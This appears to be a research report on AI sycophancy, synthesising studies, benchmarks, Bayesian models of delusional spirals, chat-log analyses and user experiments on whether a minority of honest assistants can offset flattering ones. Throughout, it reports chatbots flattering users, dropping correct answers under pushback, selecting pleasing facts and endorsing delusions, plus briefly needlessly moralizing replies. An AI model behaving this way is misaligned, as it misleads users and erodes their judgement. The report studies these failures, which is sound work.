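# Can a small share of honest AI systems keep a mostly sycophantic ecosystem truthful?

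## What sycophancy, honesty and a "small share" mean

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chat programs that run on large language models, which learn to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. People use them for code, homework, and advice about health, money, work and relationships. ChatGPT alone had reached 1 billion weekly users by 2026, according to *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). Sycophancy is the tendency of such a system to agree with, validate or praise the user regardless of the evidence. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 106 researchers in the field, and 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems.

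AI systems differ in how much they flatter, and people often consult more than one. So a minority of honest systems might keep people's beliefs accurate even if most of the answers they read are flattering. Whether that is plausible depends a good deal on what "minority" and "accurate" mean.

### How people's ratings enter training

Developers build an assistant in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge amount of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example replies to example requests. In preference training, which comes next, raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the preference model, to predict those picks, and they adjust the assistant until its answers score well with the preference model. This stage is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or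 RLHF.

The score measures approval, which is only a proxy for truth. If raters pick the agreeable answer slightly more often than its accuracy justifies, the preference model learns that bias, and training pushes the assistant towards agreeable answers.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a bias toward agreement in 15,000 pairs of answers from a public preference dataset. They had a language model label each pair on 23 features, then estimated how much each feature changed the chance that an answer was preferred. No feature changed that chance by more than about 6%, but matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. In a second test, they used the preference model behind Claude 2 to score competing replies to 266 common misconceptions.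 A persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception beat a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually won, though they lost 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

Later work makes ratings look like a weaker cause. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) compared winning and losing answers in three rating datasets. The more agreeable answer won more often, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but much of the gap came from cases where the user was right. An exception was users' false claims about moral or personal matters, where the preference depended on who was rating. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more validating answer by 23 points, while raters in Community Alignment, a project that recruited people in five countries to capture diverse values,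 leaned slightly against it.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. Preference training raised their sycophancy scores in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. These are small models, and commercial systems may differ. Still, 89% of the experts surveyed by Ye and colleagues named preference learning as the primary cause of sycophancy, which now looks too confident. Ratings can reward agreement and often fail to train it out, but a provider that stopped using them would probably still have a sycophantic model.

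### What counts as sycophancy

Four forms matter most for what people come to believe:

- Agreeing with a stated opinion. A user writes "I believe the answer is B", and the assistant picks B, though it picks C for a user who offers no opinion.
- Giving up a correct answer under pushback. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, GPT-4 correctly names China as the largest rice producer of 2020, hears that this doesn't seem right, apologises and switches to India.
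- Unearned praise. A user submits a business plan with no customers in it, and the assistant calls it visionary.
- Choosing only the true facts that please. A user who is leaning towards buying a house hears about rising prices and nothing about repairs or interest.

The last form is the hardest to catch, because someone checking the answer sentence by sentence would find no error. Researchers have also studied it less. Of the 70 papers Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 dealt with open agreement on checkable facts and 16 with slanted framing or selective evidence on matters of opinion. But their experts rated slanted and open support for a user's position as about equally sycophantic.

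Warmth is different from sycophancy. On a scale from −3 to +3, the same experts rated unwarranted praise at 1.74, but rated deference that shows only in tone or softened criticism close to neutral. A doctor can deliver a bad diagnosis kindly without changing it. The experiments in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) separated the two by giving every version of the chatbot identical instructions on tone and style and varying only how it treated the user's views. Users may find it harder to tell them apart. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire for rating chatbots, links perceived sycophancy to perceived empathy, and one of its components, excitement, is associated with a favourable view of the system.

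Sometimes the user is right, so agreement is not a fault in itself either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore count only inappropriate agreement, where the situation called for a correction or at least a qualification.

### Honest and calibrated systems

In this report, an honest system is a model or tool whose answers follow the evidence and do not change to match what the user wants to hear. Ideally it is also calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it makes 100 claims at 70% confidence, about 70 should be true. If only 50 are, it is overconfident.

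Flattery ruins calibration. Suppose one user is sure that a bill will pass, another is sure that it will fail, and an assistant tells each of them that they are 90% likely to be right. Only one of them can be right, so over many such pairs the assistant's 90% predictions come true half the time. An honest system would give both users the same estimate, such as a 60% chance that the bill passes.

Calibration alone is easy to achieve, though. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is well calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella that day. To correct anyone, an honest system also has to know something about the particular question.

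### How sycophantic current systems are

The most widely circulated figures still date from 2025. For the SycEval benchmark, Fanous and colleagues asked models mathematical and medical questions and then disputed their answers. The models behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases but changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%, as Batista and Griffiths (2026) note in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) put a user's wrong opinion before multiple-choice questions and found agreement rates between 46.6% and 95.1%. They tested seven small open models, so these rates are weak evidence of how today's leading assistants behave.

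Conlon and Schwardmann made the broadest recent measurement. They sent 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The messages covered 30 decisions, with a user leaning each way on each decision. They counted the arguments for and against the user's leaning in each reply, and all 102 models gave more supporting than opposing arguments on average. The slant is moderate, as 62% of the arguments favoured the user's side in full conversations with the chatbot from their own experiment, which was more sycophantic than about three quarters of the others.

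Models differ much more on a test of inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues presented 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, with 3,298 messages containing false, disputed or unverifiable claims. The models failed to challenge claims they should have challenged at rates from 0.18% to 47.88%. So a count of honest models on the market could find none or several, depending on whether one tests for slanted selection or for failure to correct. Rankings can even reverse between benchmarks. Ye and colleagues point out that Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which covers advice and social validation. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of SycEval, cites evidence that phrasing the user's input as a question rather than an assertion also changes the measured rate substantially.

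Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) drew on roughly 38,000 real conversations and used another Claude model as the grader. It found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they did not. In Huang's *Measuring LLM Sycophancy under Sustained Multi-Turn Pressure* (2026), a simulated user disputed answers for up to 25 turns, and every model tested gave way more often as the conversation went on.

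The sources disagree on whether sycophancy is increasing. Conlon and Schwardmann find no significant change across the market since 2024. A Russian news report, Gubailovsky's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more"), describes a Stanford study in which sycophancy was one of three known weaknesses that had grown while many others faded. Sycophancy can still fall at individual providers. Anthropic measured half as much of it in Claude Opus 4.7 as in Opus 4.6 on relationship advice. In the system card for the later Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported a marked improvement over Sonnet 4.6, but also slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are needlessly discouraging or moralizing and can also fall short of honesty.

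### What a small share is a share of

It is hard to sort models into honest and sycophantic ones, because the same model can behave differently with different people. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, found that giving Gemini 2.5 Pro a stored profile of the user raised its overly affirmative answers by 45%. In the tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a one-paragraph profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 7 points on average. Inappropriate agreement averaged 34% for messages that signalled little openness to disagreement and 14% for very open ones. A model may therefore be least likely to correct the users who most need it.

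Even if models did sort neatly into honest and sycophantic, "one in ten is honest" could describe very different situations. Suppose nine of ten systems flatter and the tenth is an honest fact-checking tool. A thousand people each read 20 answers a month. Three hundred of them get two of their 20 answers from the honest tool, and the other 700 never use it. The 300 find its answers less agreeable and give each one half the weight of a flattering answer.

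| What one counts | In the example | Honest share |
|---|---|---|
| Models on the market | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| Users reached | 300 of 1,000 | 30% |
| Answers read | 600 of 20,000 | 3% |
| Weight in people's beliefs | 1 part in 19 for 300 people, nothing for 700 | about 1.6% |

The last row could also change in the opposite direction. If the 300 trusted the tool and gave its answers five times the weight of the rest, its average weight would be about 11%, and the other three rows would stay the same.

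The number of models on the market affects a person's beliefs only indirectly. A more useful measure is their honest share, the fraction of the answers they read that come from honest systems. In this example, the honest share is 10% for 300 people and zero for everyone else, so nobody has the average share of 3%. How much weight people give those answers is a separate question, which depends on whether they can tell which answers are honest.

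### What a truthful ecosystem is

"Truthful" is also ambiguous. It could mean that people's beliefs are accurate on average, that few people end up confidently wrong, or only that anyone who looks for the truth can find it.

In Batista and Griffiths's model, average belief in the truth can stay the same while many people become confidently wrong. Suppose a thousand people start with evidence that makes a true hypothesis 40% likely and a false one 60% likely. The model assumes that people name a hypothesis as often as they think it probable, so 400 give the true one as their best guess and 600 give the false one. A sycophantic chatbot then gives each person examples that fit the hypothesis they named, and each person treats the examples as independent evidence. After enough rounds, 400 people are almost certain of the truth and 600 are almost certain of the falsehood. Average belief in the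 truth is still 40%, so by that measure the chatbot has done no harm, but 600 people are now confidently wrong and none were before.

Finding the truth on request is a much easier standard to meet. One honest system among a thousand flattering ones would be enough if people could reach it and recognise it. But nearly everyone could still be misled if hardly anyone had a reason to look. Someone whose assistant keeps confirming their view may see no need to check it.

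## What one person learns from a mixture of honest and flattering answers

Whether a few honest answers can correct someone depends on how that person interprets the others. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this to explain delusional spirals, in which people become dangerously confident of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with a chatbot. The user in the model reasons perfectly from what they assume about the chatbot, so careless thinking cannot explain the user's errors.

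### One user and one chatbot

The user is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In the model, the truth is that they are. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to their belief. Someone who thinks vaccines are 70% likely to be safe says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot draws two facts that bear on the question. Each fact points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
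3. The chatbot makes one claim. With probability π it replies sycophantically, choosing the claim that best supports the opinion it has just heard, whether or not that claim is true. Otherwise it replies impartially, picking one of the two facts at random and reporting it accurately.
4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence.

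Suppose a chatbot has two facts it could share with a user who has just voiced doubts about the flu shot. One is a study that found no link between vaccines and autism, and the other is a report of a child's severe allergic reaction to a vaccine. An impartial chatbot is equally likely to mention either. A sycophantic one mentions the allergic reaction, or falsely claims that the study found a link.

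A reassuring fact is 1.5 times as likely to turn up if vaccines are safe as if they are dangerous. A user who trusts a reassuring answer therefore multiplies their odds that vaccines are safe by 1.5, which raises their confidence from 50% to 60%. An alarming answer lowers it from 50% to 40%. After 12 more alarming answers than reassuring ones, the user is over 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous, which Chandra and colleagues call a catastrophic spiral. They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of 11 values of π, from 0 to 1, and counted how many reached that point.

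The paper tests two kinds of user. A naive user treats every answer as impartial. An informed user knows that answers may be sycophantic but starts with no idea how often, and estimates that rate, π, while also trying to work out the truth. The paper also tests a chatbot that can report only true facts but can choose which one to mention.

| | Chatbot may invent facts | Chatbot reports only true facts |
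|---|---|---|
| Naive user | Spirals rise from near zero at π = 0 to 50% at π = 1 | Fewer spirals, but still more as π rises |
| Informed user | Far fewer spirals; above the impartial baseline for π from 0.1 to 0.5, falling from 0.6 | Far fewer than for naive users; above the baseline from π = 0.2, and more than with the inventing chatbot |

Naive users spiralled significantly more often even at π = 0.1 than with a fully impartial chatbot, whether or not the chatbot could invent facts. At π = 1, a chatbot that can invent facts gives users no information about the world. It agrees with whatever they happen to say first, which makes them more likely to say it again, and half of them end up certain of the falsehood. This feedback adds to the harm done by the false claims. When Chandra and colleagues replaced the flattering inventions with random ones, naive users spiralled less often at every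 π above zero.

Informed users spiral much less often. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, notes that the axis on the chart of their spirals reaches only 1.5%, compared with 60% for naive users. A chatbot that invents facts misleads informed users most when it is moderately sycophantic. If nearly every answer matches what they have just said, they notice and discount everything, so their belief stays close to 50% and they avoid the delusion but learn almost nothing. If the chatbot flatters less often, they have good reason to listen, and a few of them are misled by an unlucky run of answers. A chatbot that flatters by selecting true facts is harder to catch, which is probably why it misleads informed users more than one that invents facts.

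Chandra and colleagues treat their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist flattery. This limit is too pessimistic in one respect, because the model's user cannot look anything up or ask someone else. Real sycophantic advice also contains more than flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann found that it still brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations.

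### From one chatbot to several

The model has only one chatbot, but it can also represent many. Suppose each answer comes from a system picked at random, and the user cannot tell the systems apart. Then it makes no difference to the user whether one chatbot is impartial in a tenth of its answers or one chatbot in ten is always impartial, so 1 − π is the honest share. This equivalence is inferred from the model, but Chandra and colleagues did not test it. It no longer holds if the user learns which answers are honest or stays with one system for a long time.

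Chandra and colleagues estimate that π is roughly 50% to 70% for real models, which would mean an honest share of 30% to 50%. The estimate comes from SycEval, where most sycophantic responses did not replace a correct answer with a wrong one, so it is only a rough guide.

The arithmetic below is new, but it uses the settings of Chandra and colleagues. Let *s* be the honest share, *q* the probability that an honest answer points towards the truth, and *p* the user's current belief in the truth. Honest answers point towards the truth at rate *q*. Flattering answers do so whenever the user has just stated the truth, which happens at rate *p*. The chance that the next answer points towards the truth is therefore

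*sq* + (1 − *s*)*p*.

A naive user's belief in the truth tends to rise when this is above one half and fall when it is below.

When someone is already convinced of the falsehood, *p* is close to zero, and they drift back towards the truth only if *s* is greater than 1/(2*q*). With *q* = 0.6, as in the simulations, the honest share must exceed 83%. This threshold falls towards 50% as honest answers approach perfect reliability, but no lower, so a minority of honest answers can't bring back a convinced user who gives every answer equal weight, however accurate those answers are.

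Undecided users look easier to help, because at *p* = 0.5 any honest share above zero makes the next answer more likely to point towards the truth than away from it. With an honest share of 10%, though, that chance is only 51%, and the drift reverses once the user's belief in the truth falls below about 49%. A single answer pointing the wrong way lowers that belief to 40%, and the next answer will most likely lower it further.

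The table shows results for naive users who start undecided and keep reading until they are 99% sure one way or the other. Here *q* = 0.6, and flatterers may invent facts.

| Honest share | Belief in the truth below which it tends to fall further | Chance of ending up sure of the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 49% | 47% |
| 50% | 40% | 31% |
| 80% | 10% | 9% |
| 100% | None | 0.8% |

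When the honest share rises from zero to 10%, only about three fewer users in a hundred end up sure of something false. Even at 80%, roughly one in eleven still does.

Forcing flattering systems to state only true facts helps little when they have many facts to choose from. If each has two, as in the simulations, a user convinced of a falsehood hears an unwelcome fact from a flatterer only when both facts point towards the truth. That happens 36% of the time, and it lowers the honest share needed to bring the user back to the truth from 83% to about 58%. But the required share rises to 81% with five facts and almost 83% with ten. Real assistants can draw on far more than ten facts about most disputed questions, so they can usually find a true one that pleases the user.

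The user's own bias makes the problem worse. *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) shows that people who sometimes misread new evidence as support for what they already believe can become almost certain of a falsehood, even when the source is neutral. Suppose users convinced of a falsehood misread one in five of the honest answers that contradict them. With *q* = 0.6, they would see only 48% of honest answers as pointing towards the truth, so even an honest share of 100% would not correct their belief.

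*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) also finds a threshold, using quite different mathematics. It treats conviction as a quantity that changes continuously. The user's scepticism pulls conviction back towards the middle, while flattery pushes it outwards with a force that depends on how strongly the assistant echoes the user and how much the user enjoys it. Above a critical level of flattery, a user with no initial leaning moves to one of two extremes instead of settling in the middle. Outside evidence can dislodge a false belief only if it is strong enough. For a user with no initial leaning, the equations imply that the strength required nearly triples when flattery rises from 1.5 to 2 times the critical level.

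### What changes when the user can recognise honest answers

Now suppose the user knows which answers are honest and ignores the rest. With *q* = 0.6, on average six out of ten honest answers point towards the truth and four point away, a net gain of two. Going from 50% to 99% confidence in the truth takes a net gain of just over 11, or about 57 honest answers. At a 10% honest share, the user would need about 570 answers in all. Someone who starts out 99% sure of the falsehood needs twice as many, but can also expect to reach 99% confidence in the truth.

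Whether users can recognise the honest answers therefore matters more than how many there are. Users who can pick them out eventually learn the truth, whatever they believed at first, even if only a tenth of the answers are honest. Without that ability, a user who is convinced of something false tends to stay convinced even when 80% of the answers are honest.

A low share of honest answers still slows learning. In the earlier example, the people who used the honest tool got two answers from it a month. At that rate 57 answers would take more than two years, and all of them would have to be about the same question. But if each honest answer pointed towards the truth 80% of the time, and the user knew this, five or six would be enough on average. An honest system whose answers on the question are accurate enough can therefore make up for being rare, provided that people know which system it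 is.

Trusting the honest source somewhat more is not enough. Imagine that a user convinced of the falsehood reads 100 answers, ten of them honest. The 90 flattering answers all push towards the falsehood, while the honest ones split six to four in favour of the truth, a net push of two. To cancel out the flattery, the user would have to let each honest answer move their belief 45 times as far as a flattering one. If honest answers were right 90% of the time, the ratio would still be about 11. Ignoring the flattering answers is much more effective, but the user has to be confident about which ones they are.

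Users can easily test for this to some extent. Ghosh and colleagues suggest starting several separate conversations from a nearly neutral position, leaning slightly one way in some and the other way in the rest. If the assistant supplies evidence for whichever side the user leans towards, it may be sycophantic. The informed user in Chandra and colleagues' model cannot run this test and has to infer flattery from the assistant's ordinary answers.

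### An experiment with people

Batista and Griffiths tested how people learn from flattering and neutral evidence in an online experiment with 557 participants, using a version of the psychologist Peter Wason's 2-4-6 task. Each participant saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. Most people guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Before the second and third rounds, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 showed them a new sequence that was supposed to follow the rule.

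The researchers varied how the chatbot chose those sequences. In one group it confirmed the participant's guess, offering 8-10-12 to someone who had said "increases by two". In another it contradicted the guess with a sequence such as 2-8-14. A third group saw even numbers from a list randomly generated beforehand, regardless of their guesses. A fourth group used GPT-5.1 with no instructions on how to choose sequences. In a fifth, the researchers told the model to be enthusiastic and make participants feel intelligent.

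With random sequences, 29.5% of participants found the rule. Only 5.9% did with the ordinary chatbot, slightly fewer than the 8.4% whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses. The rate was 11.8% with the enthusiastic chatbot and 14.1% with the contradicting one. Confidence moved in the opposite direction, rising by 5.4 points with the ordinary chatbot and 9.5 with the confirming one, but falling by 20.6 with contradicting sequences and 56.8 with random ones.

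So evidence chosen without regard to the user's guess helped people notice they were wrong much more than it helped them find the right answer. About 70% of the people who saw random sequences still missed the rule, but most of them were no longer sure of a wrong answer. That is a success if the aim is to keep people from being confidently wrong, but a partial failure if the aim is accurate beliefs.

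Two sequences were enough to do this, far fewer than the 57 answers in the calculation above, because the evidence was much stronger. A sequence such as 14-2-40 rules out "increases by two", while each fact in Chandra and colleagues' simulations shifts the odds by only 3 to 2. Many everyday questions, such as whether to change jobs or whether a friend behaved badly, are closer to the simulations because no single fact settles them.

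The gap between the ordinary chatbot and the random sequences is large and clear, but the gap in discovery between confirming and contradicting sequences could be due to chance. The exact fall in confidence is uncertain because drop-out was uneven, with 16.1% of the random-sequence group giving no final confidence rating, against 1.8% of the confirming group. The task was also abstract, with nothing at stake, and took about five minutes. Most importantly for the question of a small honest share, each participant had one kind of chatbot throughout, so the experiment compares the two ends of the scale, and the evidence on mixtures comes only from the models.

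### Records of real spirals

The best evidence on what happens over months of real use comes from people whom chatbots have harmed. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studies 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 such users, many of them from a support group. The researchers drew up 28 labels for what users and chatbots do, and had a Gemini model apply them to every message. The model's labels matched those of the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time on a sample of 560 messages.

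Moore and colleagues found sycophancy in most of the chatbot messages in these logs, giving the rate as more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. But the researchers' definition of sycophancy is broad enough to include summarising what the user said to signal understanding. Chatbots did this in 36.3% of messages, and an honest system might do it too, so the rate of sycophancy in the sense used here is probably lower.

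The logs cannot show that sycophancy caused the delusions. All 19 people had come to harm, and the study had no comparison group of people who talked to similar chatbots for as long and stayed well. Without one, we cannot tell how unusual these levels of flattery were, or how often long flattering conversations end badly. Most of the chats whose model is known were with GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The researchers also did not vary the chatbot's answers, so we cannot tell from the logs how many honest replies it would have taken to help.

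Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked more closely at who influenced whom, again in logs from 19 users. They fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, though the effect fades over time. The model fitted much better when influence ran in both directions than when users influenced chatbots but not the reverse. The strongest influence was from the chatbot's earlier messages to its later ones. It roughly tripled the odds, on average, that the chatbot's next message would endorse a delusion, while the chatbot's influence on the user raised the odds for the user's next message by about half. These are patterns in time, so they do not prove causation. Mehta and colleagues also modelled only endorsements of delusions and left refusals and corrections to future work.

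If the pattern is right, the answers within a long conversation depend on one another, whereas Chandra and colleagues assume they are independent draws. A chatbot that has endorsed a false idea will probably keep endorsing it, so asking again in the same conversation adds little. The user is more likely to get an honest answer outside that conversation.

That is roughly what happened to Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto. In May 2025, a question about pi turned into a conversation in which ChatGPT persuaded him that he had invented a new mathematics that could break encryption. According to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, he spent 300 hours on the conversation over 21 days and asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him every time. Chandra and colleagues note that he came to suspect the chatbot of sycophancy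 but continued anyway.

Brooks tried to warn the authorities and began to have doubts when nobody replied. According to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), he lost his remaining belief in the claims after he took them to Google's Gemini, which eventually told him they were impossible. An account quoted by Longreads attributes Gemini's answer to its having seen the whole scenario in the first message, whereas ChatGPT had built it up piece by piece.

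This is a single case, and the authorities' silence had already weakened his belief. Gemini was also not especially honest, since other members of the same support group describe unsettling experiences with it. But Brooks knew its answer came from a separate source with no part in the story, and he gave it more weight than 50 reassurances from ChatGPT.

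## Whether users prefer the agreeable answer

An honest system can correct only people who use it and give its answers some weight. If users avoid systems that contradict them, honest answers will make up a smaller share of what they read, however many honest systems are on the market. The results of several large experiments on this seem to conflict. In some, people clearly favoured a chatbot that took their side, but in another they liked an extra-flattering chatbot slightly less than an ordinary one.

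### Approval against disapproval

The best-known study, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the person asking to be in the wrong each time. In one dispute, a man had told his family about his wife's pregnancy three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Participants then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their imagined behavior. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

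In the live conversations, people who talked to the approving chatbot ended up about one point surer, on a seven-point scale, that they had been right, and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those whose chatbot had disapproved apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose chatbot had approved. Yet people with the approving chatbot rated its answers as better, trusted it 8% to 9% more, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

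The disapproving chatbot in the live experiment was not honest in the sense used here, because its verdict, like the agreeable chatbot's, did not depend on the evidence. The preprint, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) posted under the same title, gives the instructions for both. One chatbot had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable, whatever the user's story was. The researchers had deliberately picked kinds of conflict in which either side might have a point. People preferred a chatbot that always sided with them to one that always sided against them, which leaves open how they would have felt about one that sided with them only when they were right.

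Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their study had no neutral condition. They had found that people often took neutral replies as approval. This is a problem for honest systems too, since a balanced answer may leave someone who has behaved badly feeling vindicated.

The paper's most quoted figure is that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The 49 is a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase, and appears to be the average of the results on three sets of questions (48, 51 and 47). On general requests for advice, human replies endorsed the asker's action 39% of the time and the models' replies about 87%, which is 48 points more but 2.2 times as often. On the Reddit posts, no ratio can be calculated because the researchers had selected posts where the forum condemned the asker, which made the human rate zero.

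Those rates also exclude replies that took no explicit stance, which made up most of the total. Including all replies to the advice questions, about 25% of the models' replies explicitly endorsed the user's action, compared with 12% of the human replies, based on the preprint's figures. The gap shrinks from 48 points to 13, but the models still endorse users about twice as often as people do. The models date from 2025 or earlier and include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

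### Neutral and accurate alternatives

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a fairer comparison. In one experiment, 500 people had short conversations with three unlabelled chatbots in random order. One affirmed their views, one presented several perspectives without taking sides, and one questioned their views and offered counterarguments. Participants then picked the one they would most want to keep talking to, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who picked the challenging chatbot were more likely to mention objective advice.

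All three chatbots had the same instructions on tone, so a friendlier manner is unlikely to explain the whole preference. Better information does not seem to explain it either. In a separate experiment with 391 people, participants rated a sycophantic chatbot well above a neutral one for emotional support and making them feel valued, but about the same for practical advice and new perspectives.

The appeal of the agreeable answer also lasted throughout a three-week trial of 1,364 people. Participants talked every other day to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood from the start, and the feeling grew over the three weeks even though the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. They also found it more helpful and were more willing to act on its advice.

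Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested a chatbot designed to be accurate, unlike the ones above. They gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement, point out problems in the user's reasoning and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason, while staying respectful. Two other versions were mildly and strongly sycophantic, and a default version had no such instructions. When a simulated user pressed each version to accept wrong answers to factual questions, the objective version ended up right 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

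Two hundred people then each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of the versions. They liked the objective version least. On five-point scales, it averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default. The sycophantic versions did no better than the default on these ratings. Ordinary assistants may already agree so readily that further agreement adds little.

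The lower trust score is the most worrying of these numbers for a small honest share, because people would have to give the few honest systems' answers extra weight, and here they trusted the most reliable version less. However, Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and trust in different tasks, so participants did not knowingly prefer wrong answers. Naveed and Fain also cannot tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or how the objective version expressed it.

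### Advice on thirty decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann tested how flattering AI advice affects decisions, compared with no AI advice. In March 2026, 1,510 people in the United States each made ten decisions drawn from a set of 30. These included splitting $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, estimating a tax bill, and deciding how much of $3 to send to a stranger. The tasks came from an earlier economics paper, so the researchers could not pick ones that suited a particular result.

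For each decision, participants first indicated which way they were leaning. Then they went down one of three paths at random:

- They made the decision straight away, with no chat.
- They discussed it for up to four minutes with an ordinary chatbot running on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o.
- They discussed it with the same chatbot under an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning and their reasons.

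On average, chatting with the ordinary chatbot brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together. If flattery pushes people further the way they already lean, the chatbot should instead drive apart, for example, someone leaning towards sending the stranger most of the $3 and someone leaning towards sending almost nothing. Without a chat, people with opposite leanings ended up about 1.03 standard deviations apart, and the chatbot reduced that gap by 0.22, or roughly a fifth. The two sides moved towards each other by similar amounts. The estimates pointed towards convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks, though only ten of these results were even marginally significant on their own.

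Of 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people apart, and only 10% predicted convergence as large as the actual effect. The survey drew the experts' attention to sycophancy before they made their predictions, which may have made them more pessimistic.

Two people can converge on a wrong answer, but on tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also reduced people's errors, by 0.12 standard deviations. The most likely reason is that flattering advice still contains information. About 38% of the arguments the ordinary chatbot raised went against the user's leaning, and decisions converged more in conversations with more opposing arguments and more objective facts. The length of the chat made no difference.

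The extra instruction cut the share of opposing arguments to about 23%, and nearly all the convergence disappeared. People with opposite leanings ended up about as far apart as those who had no chat. This comes closest so far to an experiment on mixing agreeable and disagreeable content, although the mixing happens within each conversation, not across systems. If the trend between the two chatbots is a straight line, advice would start to drive people apart once the share of opposing arguments fell to about 20%. That estimate extrapolates from two points, and an opposing argument is not the same as an honest one. Still, it suggests that a minority of unwelcome content can do some good in a mostly flattering conversation.

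This looks much more hopeful than the previous section's calculations for naive users. One reason is that a single good argument can settle a question such as the size of a tax bill, while no single fact could settle the simulated user's question. Another is that real users may correct for flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann sketch a model in which people who know how much an assistant usually flatters subtract that amount and keep the information. In this model, flattery distorts decisions only when it exceeds what people expect. That would explain why the extra instruction did damage and why people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less.

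### How the results fit together

The experiments disagree less than their headlines suggest, because each compares flattery with something else.

| Study | Subject | Compared with | What users favoured | Effect on judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Personal conflicts | A chatbot told to disapprove | The sycophantic chatbot | Surer of being right, less willing to make amends |
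| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | Personal dilemmas | Neutral and challenging chatbots | The sycophantic chatbot | No detectable change in blame or perspective-taking against a neutral chatbot |
| Naveed and Fain | Policy opinions and emails | Default and accuracy-first versions | Default and sycophantic versions about equally | Opinions changed about equally often |
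| Conlon and Schwardmann | 30 decisions, mostly economic | An ordinary chatbot and no chat | The ordinary chatbot, slightly | Ordinary advice brought people together, and extra flattery undid this |

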